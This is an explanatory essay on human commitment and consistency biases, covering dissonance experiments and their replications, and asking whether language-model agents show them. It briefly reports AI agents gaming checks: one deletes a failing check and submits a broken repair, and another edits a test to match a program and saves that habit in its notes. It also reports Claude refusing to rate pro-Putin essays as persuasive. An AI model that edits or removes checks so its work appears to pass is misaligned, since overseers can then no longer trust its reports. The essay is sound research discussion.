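# Human commitment and consistency biases, and whether language-model agents share them

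## What it would mean for a language model to share a human bias

Commitment and consistency biases are tendencies to let one's earlier words, choices and actions influence later judgements more than they should. Psychologists have described people adjusting their opinions to fit what they have done, continuing to pay for failing projects, and looking hardest for evidence that agrees with a first guess. A language model is a program that learns from a large body of mostly human text to predict what text comes next. Developers now use these models to build agents, which can work on one task for hours. As an agent works, it reads a growing record of what it has written and done.

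*DistDebug-Bench* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of real faults for testing debugging agents, includes a fault catalogued as ZooKeeper-2845. ZooKeeper is a program that keeps groups of servers in agreement with one another. The bug report focuses on the quorum, the majority of servers that must agree before a change takes effect. Agents tend to go straight to the folder of quorum code and arrive at a coherent but wrong explanation, because the real cause is in a file outside that folder. Suppose one of these agents writes the wrong explanation in its notes, changes the quorum code accordingly and reruns a failing test, which still fails.

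A psychologist who knew only about people would expect an engineer to defend a diagnosis after writing it down and acting on it. The engineer might say that the test is unreliable or that the repair needs one more adjustment. That prediction could be wrong for an agent in two ways. The agent might drop the diagnosis at once, since it has no reputation to protect and perhaps nothing that corresponds to embarrassment. Or it might keep the diagnosis for reasons unrelated to having committed to it. In the ZooKeeper case, a keyword search confined to the quorum folder misses the faulty file, so the agent may never see the better explanation. An agent can also misread a result. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) describes a coding agent that ran a check after an edit, took some non-zero rows in the output as a sign of success although errors remained, deleted the check and submitted its repair. Either stubbornness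 or careless reading could explain this behavior.

### How an agent comes to read its own words

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how probable each possible next token is. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again, so the opening words of an answer are part of the input that produces the rest. Chat assistants work the same way. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, explains that a conversation reaches the model as one long sequence, in which role labels mark where each message begins and whether it came from the user, a tool or the model itself. The model's own messages are usually labelled "assistant".

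The model can use only the part of that sequence that fits in its context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the window to a working memory and distinguishes it from the far larger body of text used in training. The window holds the developer's instructions, the user's messages, tool results and the model's earlier replies. On Anthropic's current Claude models, it holds up to a million tokens. At each turn the model receives the conversation so far, and its reply is added to the input for the next turn. The model therefore receives its own earlier statements in the same form as everyone else's, as labelled text.

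Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Anthropic's software strips the reasoning of earlier turns from the history on some older Claude models and keeps it by default on newer ones, so two agents with the same visible conversation may differ in how much of their own past reasoning they read.

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model writes a request, such as to open a file or run a test. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the context, and the model reads the updated context before writing its next request. One sentence in the context can influence much of what the agent does later. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) traces an agent trying to fix a bug in Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages. At step 24, the agent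 wrongly decides that a security fix in Python explains why connections through a proxy fail. At step 25 it writes a script to test that idea, and at step 35 it applies a repair based on it.

Long tasks outgrow the context window, and developers handle this partly through compaction, in which the model summarises the history and continues in a new window that starts with the summary. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the summary keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs but omits redundant tool output. Agents may also save notes in files outside the window and read them later. Claude Code has one such file, MEMORY.md, and loads its first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first, into the context of a new session.

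A conclusion saved in an agent's notes can outlast the circumstances that justified it. *The Memory Trap* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to deal with a failing test however it thinks best. The read-only program file returns "4.2.0" where the test expects "4.1.3". The agent concludes that the test is out of date and edits it, which is a defensible choice in that session. Ten sessions later, its saved notes include the line "solution.py is always read-only" and advice to change the test to match the program. Future sessions will read that advice even if the program is wrong.

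Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts how documents such as books, news articles, code and forum discussions continue, and the training procedure adjusts its internal numbers to improve those predictions. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that predicting human writing well requires some representation of the people in it. For example, to continue a story about a man whose former colleague asks him for a reference for a job he wants himself, the model needs some representation of what he wants. Post-training then uses dialogues between a user and an assistant to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and poor ones less likely. A model could learn to stand by its earlier words in either stage, by imitating people in pretraining or by being rewarded for it in post-training.

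### When consistency is reasonable

Consistency is agreement between what someone says or does now and what they said or did before. A commitment is an earlier statement, choice or action that ties someone to a position, so that abandoning the position later means going back on what they said or did. A bias is a systematic departure from good reasoning, which means its errors tend in a particular direction, unlike random slips. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) describes human cognitive biases as "structured deviations from idealized rationality", and this structure lets experimenters elicit and measure them.

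By that definition there is nothing wrong with consistency as such. An earlier answer is often good evidence, especially if its author had more time or more information then. Suppose the ZooKeeper agent had read the logs of every server before it wrote its note, and suppose that diagnoses made with that much care are right four times in five. When the agent returns to the note after the logs have dropped out of its context, it should begin with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the diagnosis. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, gives the next step:

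odds after the test = odds before the test × (chance of this result if the diagnosis is right ÷ chance of this result if it is wrong)

Before the test is run, the odds that the diagnosis is right are 4 to 1. If the test is erratic, and after the repair would fail half as often with a right diagnosis as with a wrong one, a failure lowers those odds to 2 to 1, or a probability of about 67%. The agent should still favour its diagnosis, and it would be a mistake to call that stubborn. If the test is dependable, and would fail one time in twenty with a right diagnosis and every time with a wrong one, a failure lowers the odds from 4 to 1 to 1 to 5, or about 17%. An agent that then went on repairing the quorum code as though its explanation were probably true would be giving the note more weight than it deserves as evidence, and only that excess weight counts as bias.

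The correct weight for a note also depends on what else is in the context window. While the logs are still there, a note derived from them adds little, and an agent that counts both counts much of the same evidence twice. Once compaction has removed the logs, the note replaces them as evidence and deserves serious weight. Some good reasons for consistency are unrelated to evidence. A half-finished redesign can leave a program worse than either the old or the new design would, and a user may have made plans based on what the agent announced. A sensible decision takes these future effects of switching into account.

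A note from another agent that had read the same logs with the same care should count for the same 4 to 1.

### Three claims and the ownership test

The statement that a language model "has" a human bias can mean any of three things, each more demanding than the one before:

1. **Same behaviour.** Put in a comparable situation, the model does what people do.
2. **Same conditions.** The behaviour grows stronger and weaker under the same circumstances as it does in people.
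3. **Same cause.** The process that produces the behaviour in people produces it in the model too.

Researchers can test whether a model behaves as people do by turning a psychology experiment into a prompt. To test for anthropomorphism, the habit of ascribing human traits to things that are not human, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) attributes a piece of subjective information to a machine in one version and to a human author in the other, then asks the model how credible it is. A human-like answer is evidence only about the model's output, and Capraro (2026), in *LLMorphism*, warns that similar language does not imply a similar cognitive architecture. Capraro is warning against the conclusion that human minds work like language models, but the inference that language models work like human minds is just as weak. A model may also have encountered descriptions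 of the classic experiments during pretraining, in which case it could reproduce the known result without having the bias.

Imitating a human bias is easier than also matching the conditions under which it appears. In *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, Taylor, Bastos and colleagues recommend comparing characteristic patterns of error and bias instead of concentrating on whether an animal or machine succeeds at a task, because many different processes can generate any one behaviour. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) takes a somewhat similar approach. It examines whether a more complex preceding dialogue changes the bias in people's choices, and whether the choices of simulated participants shift in the same way. In some versions, however, the prompt tells the models to act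 like humans, and a match obtained that way would not show what they do without that instruction.

The strongest claim is that the bias has the same cause in people and in models. In people, one candidate cause is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort said to arise when beliefs and actions conflict. *Machine Psychometrics* lists different kinds of candidates for artificial agents, including training data, reinforcement learning, prompt structure and failures to retrieve information. Two systems could behave the same way under a fair range of conditions even if the causes were different.

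The main tool for going beyond the same-behaviour claim is the ownership test, an experiment that changes only whether earlier text or work appears as the model's own. This is hard to arrange with people, because they usually remember what they wrote. With a language model, a researcher can supply a prefilled history by placing text in the context as if the model had written it. OpenAI's *Get a model response*, a reference page for programmers, states that messages under the assistant label are "presumed" to come from the model. The method has limits, since Anthropic uses cryptographic signatures to check that blocks of Claude's reasoning are genuine, but Hugging Face documents a way to prefill the reasoning of models that expose it as a separate field.

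Running this experiment on the ZooKeeper agent would require three copies of the same session. The agent would find the wrong diagnosis in its own notes in the first copy, in another agent's notes in the second, and in notes with no named author in the third. It would then read the same failed test in each copy. If it defended the diagnosis equally in all three, it would be behaving like the stubborn engineer, but ownership could not be the reason. An account based on commitment predicts that it would defend the diagnosis more strongly in the first copy. That result would support the same-conditions claim on one important condition, while the same-cause claim would remain possible but unproven.

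A model that gives the same answer twice may be running the same process twice, without being influenced by its first answer. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) therefore plants a position that the model did not prefer when first asked, and attributes it to the model, the user or another AI. If the model then defends that position, its original preference cannot be the explanation. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) also varies the stated author of a text, and records both how reliable the model rates the text and whether it corrects a wrong answer. The choice of measure matters because a model might rate its own work a little generously and still correct it.

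Other experiments change the role label itself. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, take a false step such as 5 × 16 = 96 and either leave it only in the model's own reasoning or also repeat it word for word as a user's message, a calculator's output or an entry in memory. The instruction to check the work is the same in every version. The comparison calls for caution because the wrong claim appears once in the own-reasoning version but twice in the others, so repetition and prominence change along with the label. To separate these influences, Chen and colleagues add versions that mark the claim with plain brackets, a prefix or tags but no role label.

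Changing the label on a claim can also change more than whose claim it appears to be. Crediting the claim to the user can cause sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user beyond what the evidence supports. Labels can also carry information about reliability. A calculator's output deserves more trust in arithmetic than unaided reasoning does, and a model might have good reasons to rate its own work above or below a stranger's. The cleanest comparison is between a claim labeled as the model's own and the same claim credited to another assistant of the same kind that had the same information. Even then, a difference in how the model treats the claim is a bias only if it is larger than the difference in reliability implied by the labels would justify.

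Four human biases supply the behaviour for these comparisons:

- **Opinion change after acting:** people who argue for a view they do not hold may afterwards move towards it.
- **Foot-in-the-door:** people who have granted a small request become more likely to grant a larger one.
- **Escalation of commitment:** people put more into a failing course of action because they are responsible for having begun it.
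- **Confirmation bias:** people seek, interpret or remember evidence in ways that favour what they already believe.

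## Cognitive dissonance and its rival explanations in people

The best-known explanation of why people move towards a view after arguing for it is cognitive dissonance, which the American psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1957. Other psychologists have since offered several alternatives. The explanations differ on whether the change comes from discomfort, a threatened self-image or simply an inference, so they also differ on what a language model would need to have to change its answers for the same reason people do.

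### Festinger's theory

Festinger used the word "cognition" for anything a person knows or believes about the world, themselves or their own behaviour. Many pairs of cognitions are irrelevant to each other. Two relevant cognitions are consonant if one follows from the other, and dissonant if, considering only those two, the opposite of one would follow from the other. "I smoke" and "smoking will make me ill" are dissonant. "Follow" has a looser meaning here than in logic, because what a person expects to follow depends on culture and experience.

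The theory holds that dissonance is uncomfortable, so people try to reduce it, much as hungry people look for food. It also holds that people avoid situations and information that would probably increase their dissonance.

How much dissonance a person has depends on the balance of reasons. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, treat the total as a function of

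D ÷ (D + C)

where D is the sum of the dissonances involving a particular cognition, such as the knowledge of having said something, and C is the sum of the consonances. Important cognitions count for more. Suppose a student thinks a task was dull, and this opinion has a weight of 4, but he tells someone that the task was fun. If his reasons for saying so have a weight of 1, the ratio is 4/5, or 0.80. If they have a weight of 12, it is 4/16, or 0.25. (The weights are only for illustration, since nobody can read them off a person.)

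A smoker can reduce dissonance by quitting, by deciding that the medical evidence is weak or by finding reasons to keep smoking. Festinger expected people to change whichever cognition was easiest to change. A student who has just praised a task aloud can hardly deny to himself that he did so, but he can easily revise his opinion of the task.

### One dollar or twenty dollars

Festinger and Carlsmith tested this with 71 male students at Stanford University. Each student spent half an hour loading 12 spools onto a tray with one hand, emptying it and loading it again. He then spent half an hour turning 48 square pegs, a quarter turn at a time. Afterwards the experimenter told him, falsely, that the study compared people who had heard in advance that the tasks were fun with people who had heard nothing.

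The experimenter then told students in two of the three groups that the assistant who usually talked to the next participant could not come, and offered each student either one dollar or twenty dollars to stand in. The next participant, a young woman who secretly worked for the experimenters, said a friend had found the experiment boring. Most students assured her that it was interesting. The control group skipped this conversation. An interviewer who did not know each student's group then asked for ratings, supposedly for the psychology department's survey of its own experiments.

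*Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* gives these averages, for 20 students in each group:

| Rating | Control | One dollar | Twenty dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment of the tasks (−5 to +5) | −0.45 | +1.35 | −0.05 |
| Wish to join a similar experiment (−5 to +5) | −0.62 | +1.20 | −0.25 |
| Scientific importance (0 to 10) | 5.60 | 6.45 | 5.18 |
| Amount learned (0 to 10) | 3.08 | 2.80 | 3.15 |

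The first row matters most because it covers what the students had lied about. Students paid one dollar rated the tasks as more enjoyable than either other group did, and both differences were statistically significant. On Festinger's theory, the smaller payment should change opinions more. Both paid groups told the same lie, but twenty dollars was a good reason to tell it and one dollar was barely enough, so the one-dollar students had more dissonance left to remove. If rewards simply made people like whatever they had done to earn them, the twenty-dollar group should have changed most. Festinger's prediction applies only when the smaller payment is enough to get the person to comply.

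Earlier researchers had offered a simpler explanation, that people who improvise a speech persuade themselves by thinking up arguments. If so, the one-dollar students may have persuaded themselves more because they tried harder. Festinger and Carlsmith had secretly recorded the conversations, and two raters who did not know what each student had been paid scored them. The twenty-dollar students scored slightly higher on all five measures, including persuasiveness (5.50 against 4.79 out of 10).

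The exclusions are more worrying. Festinger and Carlsmith dropped 11 students, seven of them from the one-dollar group, and two of those seven had told the woman that the experiment was really boring. Someone who refuses to lie about a dull task will probably go on calling it dull. With only 20 students in a group, leaving out even a few such people could raise the one-dollar average without any change of opinion.

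### What the rival accounts require

Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, from the 1960s, does not rely on discomfort. It holds that people often work out their own attitudes as an onlooker would, from what they did and the circumstances in which they did it. An onlooker who hears a student praise a task for one dollar may conclude that he means it, but a payment of twenty dollars would explain the praise even if he didn't enjoy the task. According to the theory, the student draws the same conclusion about himself. *Attitude change and attitude attribution* (1973) tested this idea directly by pairing participants with observers, who watched them do the dull task and then act insincerely about it. The observers' guesses about how much the participants had enjoyed the task largely matched the participants' own answers, so inference alone can produce much of the pattern. However, the observers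 guessed the least enjoyment for participants who had acted by choice, which contradicted existing theories of how people make such guesses.

Elliot Aronson kept the idea of discomfort but, according to the textbook A First Look, held that it arises when a cognition conflicts with a person's self-concept. A student who misleads a stranger should therefore feel dissonance if he thinks of himself as honest, but not if he expects to lie when it suits him. In Claude Steele's broader self-affirmation theory, the threat is to a person's general sense of being good and capable. Anything that restores this sense should then relieve the pressure, even if the lie and the opinion still conflict. Steele and Liu reported in 1983 that affirming the self did reduce attitude change.

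Joel Cooper and Russell Fazio argued in 1984 that people feel dissonance not because of inconsistency itself but when they hold themselves responsible for a bad result they could have foreseen, such as a stranger wasting an hour on spools because of what they told her. They added that people feel responsible only if they think they had a choice. Eddie Harmon-Jones and colleagues replied in 1996, reporting experiments in which attitudes changed even though no harm followed. Harmon-Jones also proposed an action-based account of what the discomfort might be for. In this account, conflicting cognitions make it harder to act decisively, and bringing opinions into line helps people do what they have committed to.

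The table adds self-persuasion, the explanation that Festinger and Carlsmith tried to exclude with their tape recordings.

| Account | Felt arousal or discomfort | Memory of the act | Prior self-image | Perceived choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissonance (Festinger) | Yes | Yes | No | Not strictly, but strong pressure weakens the effect |
| Self-perception (Bem) | No | Yes, or a record of it | No | Yes, the act must look free |
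| Self-consistency (Aronson) | Yes | Yes | Yes, a specific expectation of oneself | Usually |
| Self-affirmation (Steele) | Yes, as a threat to the self | Yes | Yes, a general sense of worth | Usually |
| Responsibility (Cooper and Fazio) | Yes | Yes, including its consequences | No | Yes |
| Action-based (Harmon-Jones) | Yes | Yes, as a commitment | No | Helps, but is not essential |
| Self-persuasion | No | Only of the arguments | No | No |

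"Memory" here may mean only awareness of the act while the opinion is changing. Experiments on people with amnesia address how much longer the memory has to last. A language-model agent has a record of its acts as long as they remain in its context window, and a prompt can tell it that it is free to refuse. Self-perception and self-persuasion therefore fit it most easily. The other explanations require discomfort or a self-image, and a change in the agent's stated opinion would not show that it had either.

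### Evidence for arousal

Most of the accounts in the table require people to feel something, and the main evidence that they do comes from an experiment that misled students about the effects of a pill. Zanna and Cooper (1974), in *Dissonance and the pill*, had 77 male first-year students take a pill, supposedly for a separate experiment. The experimenters told one group that it would make them tense, another that it would relax them and a third that it would have no side effects. The students then wrote essays against their own views, some with a free choice and some without.

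In the third group, students with a free choice moved further towards the essay's position than students without one, as dissonance researchers expected. This difference nearly vanished among students who expected the pill to make them tense, presumably because they blamed the pill for their unease rather than the essay. It grew among students who expected the pill to relax them, perhaps because unease seemed more serious when it came despite a calming pill. Bem's theory does not easily explain this result, because if students merely infer their attitudes from having freely written the essay, they have no unease to attribute to the pill.

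Physical measurements give less clear results. Croyle and Cooper (1983), in *Dissonance arousal*, recorded the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating, in 30 students. Those who freely wrote against their own views showed more of these rises than the others, but they did not change their attitudes. They may have blamed the recording equipment for how they felt, as the students in the earlier experiment blamed the pill. That would make the result consistent with the theory, but the explanation is weak until someone tests it separately, because it lets the theory account for both attitude change and its absence. Losch and Cacioppo (1990), in *Cognitive dissonance may enhance sympathetic tonus*, gave people something other than a pill to blame, because critics had objected that a pill has unpleasant associations of its own. They concluded that people change their attitudes to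 get rid of a negative feeling, not to reduce arousal itself.

### The 39-laboratory replication

From the late 1960s, researchers increasingly varied how much choice participants had, rather than how much they were paid, as Festinger and Carlsmith had done. In their standard method, induced compliance, researchers get people to argue against their own view and then ask them for their view again. Participants who know they could have refused have less excuse for what they wrote, so their views should change more.

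The largest test of this prediction is *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024). Its 39 laboratories, in 19 countries, recruited 4,898 students and kept 3,822 for the main analysis. The procedure was based on another of Croyle and Cooper's 1983 experiments, which tested 30 students and found an effect of d = 2.40, meaning that the group averages lay 2.4 standard deviations apart. A typical effect in social psychology is about 0.4.

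In nearly all the laboratories, the topic was a rise in tuition fees. Students had up to five minutes to write arguments in favour, supposedly for a university committee. The experimenter reminded the free-choice group that the task was voluntary, asked whether they were willing and gave them a consent form to sign. The experimenter told the low-choice group to begin. A third group, also free to refuse, wrote about other policies that a future committee should consider. Most students had given their opinion of the fee rise in a survey at least a week earlier.

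| Average | Fee essay, free choice | Fee essay, low choice | Neutral essay, free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to refuse (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy afterwards (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change since the earlier survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

Having a free choice made the students feel freer, by about two points, but had no detectable effect on their final attitudes (d = −0.03, 95% CI −0.10 to 0.04). The result stayed the same when Vaidis and colleagues removed students who had ignored the instructions. An earlier pooling of induced-compliance studies had put the effect at 0.81.

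Students who argued for the fee increase under free choice ended more favourable to it than students who wrote the neutral essay (d = 0.26), and their attitudes had changed more since the first survey (d = 0.31). The effect was modest. Support in the neutral group also rose by 0.47, so arguing for the increase accounts for only about half of the first group's one-point rise, and that group still ended firmly opposed.

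It is hard to tell which account explains this remaining half point. Students who wrote in favour of the fee rise felt more conflicted, which Festinger would have expected but self-perception theory does not predict. However, the results do not suggest that this discomfort caused the change in attitude. In the free-choice essay group, the most uncomfortable students were the least favourable to the policy. If discomfort were driving the change, controlling for it should have narrowed the gap between the essay and neutral groups, but it widened the gap. The students who most disliked higher fees may have felt the most discomfort and changed their attitudes the least. Vaidis and colleagues ran this analysis only after seeing the main results, and they had not designed the study to measure the role of feelings.

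Self-persuasion remains a good candidate explanation, because only the fee-essay groups spent several minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees. Vaidis and colleagues accept that they cannot rule it out, but they give dissonance some credit because it also explains the conflict. That seems generous, since the conflict does not predict whose attitudes changed.

### The dispute over the replication

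Other psychologists objected, and Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied for the replication team in *When Replication Fails*. In the most serious objection, Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones argued that students in the low-choice group may also have felt free enough to experience dissonance. The group's average rating for felt freedom was 4.44, close to the middle of the scale. Pauer and colleagues pointed out that people now constantly hear that taking part in research is voluntary. They also reanalysed the data and found that essay writers who felt freer changed their attitudes more.

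Sleegers and colleagues replied that low-choice participants had felt even freer in nine earlier studies, which researchers had still read as support for dissonance. They also suggested another explanation for the correlation, that students strongly opposed to higher fees might both feel less free while writing and be harder to persuade. They noted that the objections conflict, because Pauer and colleagues assume in their analysis that more choice steadily brings more change, while other theorists treat choice as all or nothing. If the effect is gradual, a two-point difference in felt freedom should have produced some difference in opinion. If the effect instead depends on a threshold, the low-choice students may already have passed it, but nobody has established where it lies.

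The critics also suggested that the students had blamed the COVID-19 pandemic for their discomfort, and that a short unrelated task before the essay had weakened the effect. Sleegers and colleagues answered that if the students had blamed the pandemic, the effect of the essay should have disappeared as well. This is not decisive, because self-persuasion could have produced that effect without any discomfort to blame on the pandemic. They argued more convincingly that people are almost always doing something before they act against their opinions, so an effect that a brief unrelated task can remove would hardly ever occur outside a laboratory.

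The older evidence in this dispute is weak. Sleegers and colleagues collected 104 induced-compliance studies and found an average of fewer than 17 people per condition. A two-group comparison needs 86 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology, and none of the earlier studies had that many. None had registered its hypotheses and analyses in advance either. Zanna and Cooper's pill experiment had ten people per condition, and the 1996 experiments on harmless consequences had ten or eleven. The case for arousal is therefore suggestive at best. Sleegers and colleagues claim only to have cast doubt on one widely used way of demonstrating Festinger's theory, not to have refuted it.

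This affects what would count as human-like behaviour in a machine. Researchers have long used free choice to distinguish dissonance from mere persuasion, so the essay experiments on OpenAI's model GPT-4o vary it. Yet a model whose opinion moved more when it had a choice would fit the textbook account of people better than it would fit the results from the largest sample of people.

### Choices reveal preferences as well as changing them

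Jack Brehm introduced a different test of dissonance in 1956, the free-choice experiment. People rate a set of objects, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen object's rating usually rises and the rejected one's falls. Psychologists call this "spreading", and they long took it as evidence that choosing changes attitudes, because people can reduce dissonance by liking the chosen object more and the rejected one less.

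Chen and Risen objected in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that ratings can spread apart after a choice even when no attitude has changed. Suppose that 100 people each rate two posters, A and B, at 6 out of 10, but every rating is off by a point. Fifty of the people really like A at 7 and B at 5, and the other fifty the reverse. Each person picks the poster they really prefer. When they rate the posters again, the errors cancel out on average, so the chosen posters average 7 and the rejected ones 5. The ratings have spread by 2 points, although everyone likes both posters exactly as much as before.

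A control group that rates the posters twice without choosing does not solve the problem. Posters A and B would each average 6 both times, because the researcher cannot tell who prefers which. When people do choose, their choices reveal which poster they already preferred, and the researcher then mistakes that preference for an effect of choosing.

The same error can affect the choices themselves. In one study that Chen and Risen discuss, young children and monkeys chose between two treats, A and B, that they had seemed to like equally, and then between the rejected B and a third treat, C. The researchers expected that if the first choice had no effect, B would be chosen half the time. But of the six possible orders of preference, only three rank A above B, and only one of those three ranks B above C. B should therefore be chosen about one third of the time, and the children chose it 37%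 of the time.

To measure the artefact in adults, Chen and Risen had students rank 15 art prints twice and choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half made the choice before the second ranking and half after it. In the first experiment, with 80 students, the two prints spread by an average of 2.20 places when the choice came before the second ranking and 1.75 when it came afterwards, too late to affect the rankings. In the second experiment, 100 students expected to receive the print they chose. The average spreads were 1.94 and 0.94 places, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Choosing may well have had some effect there, but about half of the apparent change would have occurred without it.

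Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, found that the theorem behind the objection is wrong as stated, although part of it can be saved. They also note that spreading occurs in blind-choice experiments, where people choose without seeing the options. Such a choice cannot reveal an existing preference, so these experiments are better evidence that choosing changes what people like. Induced-compliance experiments largely avoid the problem when nearly everyone complies, because complying then reveals little about the person. The problem returns when some people refuse, so the students whom Festinger and Carlsmith left out matter more than their number suggests.

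A language model's answers are noisy in the same way. The software normally picks tokens with some randomness, so a model may rate a plan 6 in one run and 7 in the next with nothing else changed. If a researcher takes one rating of each plan, has the model choose between plans that tied, and then asks for one more rating, the chosen plans' ratings will tend to rise even if choosing has no effect on the model. This problem is easier to fix with models than with people, because the researcher can average many separate ratings before the choice, or use a prefilled history to decide at random which plan the model appears to have chosen.

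## Does writing an essay change a model's stated opinion?

*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) reports an induced-compliance experiment on GPT-4o that began in October 2024. The model rated Vladimir Putin more highly after writing an essay in his favour, and lower after writing one against him. Its ratings moved further when the researchers offered it a choice of essay. They concluded from this effect of choice that GPT-4o has a working equivalent of the human self.

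The evidence that the essays changed GPT-4o's ratings is strong, but the inference that GPT-4o has a self is much weaker because it depends on how the model responded to a few words in a prompt.

### The Putin essays

The first study consisted of 150 separate conversations with GPT-4o on the ChatGPT website. In 50 of them the model wrote about 600 words in favour of Putin, in 50 it wrote against him, and in 50 it wrote about the normal distribution as a control. The researchers said they were collecting essays for a future experiment and told the model, "You can freely choose which type of essay to write," but added that they already had several essays on one side and needed more on the other. Experimenters use the same method with people because it leaves participants formally free to choose but leads nearly all of them to write the requested essay.

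The researchers then told GPT-4o that the next task was unrelated, and that it should disregard the essay and give its "true perceptions" of Putin from its broad knowledge of the world. It rated him from 1 to 7 on his overall leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic policies and his vision. They asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation so that no rating could influence another.

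They combined the four ratings into one standardised score, on which 0 is the average of all the conversations and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The score averaged 1.04 after a favourable essay, 0.00 after the control essay and −1.03 after a hostile one. On the original scale, where 4 means neither good nor bad, the rating for overall leadership averaged 4.71, 3.91 and 3.17. Favourable and hostile essays each moved that rating about three quarters of a point from the control average.

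Lehr and colleagues emphasise that these effects (d = 2.16 for the favourable essay and 1.80 for the hostile one) are far larger than those in human research, but the comparison is misleading because d is the shift divided by the spread of the answers. In human studies, most of that spread comes from differences of opinion, whereas here it comes from running one model many times and getting much the same answer each time. The leadership ratings had a spread of only about 0.44 points, so a shift of 0.8 points produced d = 1.83. If the ratings came from people and had a spread of 1.8 points, the same shift would give d of about 0.45.

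After the control essay, GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership just below neutral and his effect on Russia as slightly negative (3.03). A hostile essay hardly conflicted with those ratings, so dissonance theory gives no reason to expect it to lower them. Yet it lowered the leadership rating almost as much as a favourable essay raised it. Self-persuasion would explain the drop, because writers can be moved by new arguments for a view they already lean towards.

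### How much the offer of a choice added

The second study had 900 conversations, 150 in each of six groups. Half kept the wording about free choice. In the other half, the researchers told GPT-4o that it "must" write a particular essay and ended with an order such as "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin." The combined scores were:

| Essay | No choice | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
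| Control | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |
| Gap between the two Putin essays | 1.76 | 2.32 |

The gap was 1.76 when the researchers ordered the essay, about three quarters of the 2.32 gap when they offered a choice. Choice therefore added 0.56. Measured against the control group, it added 0.29 in the favourable direction and 0.27 in the hostile direction. The raw effect of choice was much larger for favourable essays (d = 0.98) than for hostile ones (d = 0.25) because the choice wording also raised ratings slightly in general, including those in the control group.

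The effect of choice varied across the four questions. Choice enlarged the shift in ratings of Putin's overall leadership after both favourable and hostile essays. It enlarged the shift for his effect on Russia only after favourable essays, and for his economic policies only after hostile ones. It made no reliable difference to how the essays affected ratings of his vision. If the model were bringing its whole opinion of Putin into line with a choice, the pattern would probably be more even.

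Lehr and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o simply wrote better essays when it had a choice. They had another model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, rate all 600 Putin essays on how good a leader the writer seemed to think Putin was, how positively the essay portrayed him, how clear the writing was, and how satisfying the argument would be to a reader who agreed. The ratings differed slightly between the groups, but adjusting for all four reduced the extra gap from 0.56 to 0.53, so these differences explain very little of it.

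The check is useful but indirect. The researchers first wanted to rate persuasiveness, but in an early trial Claude refused to call favourable essays persuasive and gave lower scores to the more favourable ones. They substituted a rating of how "satisfying to someone who agrees" each essay was, and the essays could still differ in ways that none of the four ratings measured. It would be cleaner to prefill the conversation history with the same essay after both kinds of prompt, so that its quality could not vary.

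Claude's ratings can also be used to estimate how far GPT-4o moved towards the views in its essays. When GPT-4o had a choice, Claude placed the writer of the average favourable essay at 6.55 on the seven-point leadership scale. GPT-4o's own rating was 3.83 after the control essay and 4.55 after the favourable one, so it moved 0.72 of the 2.72 points between the control rating and Claude's rating of the essays, or about 27%. When the researchers ordered the essay, it moved about 19% of the way. The results for hostile essays were similar, at 28% with a choice and 18% without. GPT-4o did not come to agree with its essays in any of the four groups.

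### Pilot studies and other leaders

Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT mimics human cognitive dissonance in psychological experiments, study finds*, quotes Lehr as having predicted that favourable text would simply make later text more favourable, and as saying that the result made his jaw drop. He did not set out to find an effect of choice, which counts somewhat in the finding's favour, as does the team's decision to register its plan before collecting the 900 conversations.

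The team had run 12 pilot studies by then. In every one the ratings moved in the direction of the essay, but the extra effect of choice varied. It was clear in the first two pilots, uncertain in the next two, and not clearly present in either of the two pilots that asked about Putin's leadership style. Lehr and colleagues describe the effect as "requiring some experimental finesse to elicit", although they consider it strong and fairly consistent.

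According to Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?*, replications with essays about the Chinese president Xi Jinping and the Egyptian president Abdel Fattah el-Sisi confirmed the result. The pilots with these two leaders were less consistent. In one with 20 conversations per group, the essays changed GPT-4o's rating of Xi's leadership, but having a choice of what to write made no significant difference. The researchers then added a question after the essay, asking the model to agree that it had, or had not, freely chosen what to write. With this question, choice increased the shift for Xi after both favourable and unfavourable essays. For Sisi, in groups of 10 to 15 conversations, it did so only after favourable essays.

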